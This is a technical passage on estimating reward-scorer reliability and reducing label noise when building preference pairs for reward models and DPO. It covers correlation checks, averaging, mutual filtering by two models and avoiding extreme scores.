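The simplest check is to score a few hundred pools twice. The developer subtracts each pool's mean score, so that differences in prompt difficulty do not inflate the result, and then calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. This correlation is an upper limit on the reliability λ, because a bias towards long answers appears in both sets and counts as agreement. The check is useless for a trained reward model that always gives the same text the same score.

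Comparing different scorers also reveals errors that one scorer repeats. If three scorers make independent errors, and r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the correlations between their scores within pools, the reliability of the first is

$$\lambda_1=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

For example, if the first scorer correlates at 0.6 with the second and 0.5 with the third, and the second and third correlate at 0.4, their reliabilities are 0.75, 0.48 and 0.33 respectively. Biases that the scorers share raise the correlations and can make all three look more reliable than they are.

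Zhao and colleagues compared judge models on 2,000 answers and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.88 among the three strongest. Putting these into the formula would give reliabilities of nearly 0.9, but that probably overstates how reliable the scores are for pairing. The answers came from 1,000 different documents, so the judges could agree because some documents were harder than others. Pairing depends on whether they agree about several responses to the same prompt.

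Only a check against human judgement can reveal errors that all the scorers share. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, suggest estimating a dataset's overall error rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of it. For choosing a pairing rule, it is more useful to draw equal numbers of pairs from several ranges of the score gap, including the widest, and have people judge them without seeing the scores.

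If errors are normal and reliability is 0.5, the labels should be correct for 76% of pairs with a gap of one standard deviation and 92% of pairs with a gap of two. If accuracy levels off well below these figures, or falls at the widest gaps, the extreme scores probably contain large errors. With a hundred pairs in each range of gaps, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. Human judgements contain errors too, so having two people judge some of the same pairs helps show how much accuracy to expect.

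The same sample can show whether the scorer overvalues length. It does if it scores the longer response higher in 85% of pairs and people prefer the longer response in 60%. The comparison works equally well for lists, headings or any other feature that a developer suspects the scorer overvalues.

### Averaging scores and requiring agreement

Averaging several scores for the same response reduces random error. If each score has reliability λ and the errors are independent, the average of k scores has reliability

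$$\lambda_k=\frac{k\lambda}{1+(k-1)\lambda}$$

Averaging three scores that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a score with a reliability of 0.75, which reduces wrong labels on random pairs from 25% to 17%. The median protects better against occasional large errors. If three runs score a response 5, 5.5 and 10, the mean is 6.8 and the median is 5.5. Neither the mean nor the median corrects an error that occurs in every run.

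In the segmentation study, Kalisch and colleagues also scored each outline by its average agreement with five models. The late-training result was 0.591, compared with 0.565 for the single judge. But a different kind of judge, which predicted outline quality directly, reached 0.585 without averaging, so the improvement may not have come from averaging.

Another option is to keep a pair only if a second scorer agrees with its label. Zhang and colleagues built this idea into training by using two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the 70% or 80% of pairs with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. A low loss means the model already orders the pair as labelled. Training moves from pairs with wide predicted margins to pairs with narrow ones, so that the two models progress at a similar pace.

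They tested the method on Anthropic's preference data with randomly flipped labels. The next table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models identify the better of two responses.

| Training | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Easy pairs first, no filtering | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Easy pairs first, model filters its own pairs | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
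| Easy pairs first, two models filter for each other | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

A model that filtered its own training pairs did worse than one that used them all, presumably because it kept the pairs that matched its own mistakes. With two models, filtering did better than using all the pairs. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models gave only 68.8%, so the benefit did not come simply from having a second model.

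Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to DPO, with two language models filtering pairs for each other. The average win rate, counting ties as half, was 76.3%, compared with 71.6% for the best alternative, the bias-corrected loss. However, all the added errors were random. A second scorer helps most against a shared bias when its training data or method differs from the first scorer's.

If all the available scorers share a bias, a developer can match the two responses in each pair on the feature the scorers are suspected of favouring, as Liu and colleagues did with the number of claims. The score gap then comes mostly from other differences. But matching also discards pairs in which the longer response was better because it contained more useful information, so a loose limit on how much the responses may differ is safer than a strict one.

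### Avoiding the extremes and dropping noisy prompts

When the scorer makes large errors on single responses, a less extreme pair is safer. In the pool with the overrated response, pairing the second-highest score with the second-lowest gives a good pair, with true qualities of 9.1 and 5.4. If the scorer had made no mistake, the same rule would have paired 7.8 with 4.9, and the developer would have lost the best response and much of the quality gap. If 2% of responses are overrated, the chosen response in a pool of eight is overrated about 1% of the time under this rule, compared with 15% under max-min pairing.

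A smaller pool also avoids extremes. When Kalisch and colleagues reduced the pool from 32 candidates to eight, the late result of top-against-random pairing rose from 0.565 to 0.594, matching random pairing with 32. For language models, the 400-sample experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports avoiding the lowest scores in large pools but shows no consistent benefit from avoiding the highest. Neither shrinking the pool nor avoiding extreme scores would do much against a systematic bias, such as one towards length, because the second-longest response is usually long as well.

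Finally, a developer can drop prompts whose scores vary no more than the scorer's own error. If repeated scoring shows that the error has a standard deviation of s_e and a pool's scores have a standard deviation of s, the reliability for that prompt is roughly

$$\lambda_{\text{prompt}}\approx 1-\frac{s_e^2}{s^2}$$

With an error of 0.7 points, this gives 0.51 for a pool with a standard deviation of 1 point, but only 0.13 when the standard deviation is 0.75 points. The estimate is rough for a single prompt because the standard deviation of eight scores is uncertain by about a quarter. It is therefore more useful in clear cases than in borderline ones.

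None of these studies tested this filter separately, but Zhao and colleagues' data show what happens when scores carry little information. Both reconstructions had a detail score of zero in 22.6% of their Wikipedia pairs, and Wikipedia gained the least from DPO of their six types of text.

For max-min pairing, the minimum gap should increase with the number of responses per prompt. If eight equally good responses are scored with an error of 0.7 points, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2 points. With 16 responses it is 2.5 points, so a fixed minimum of 2 would keep most prompts whose responses are equally good.
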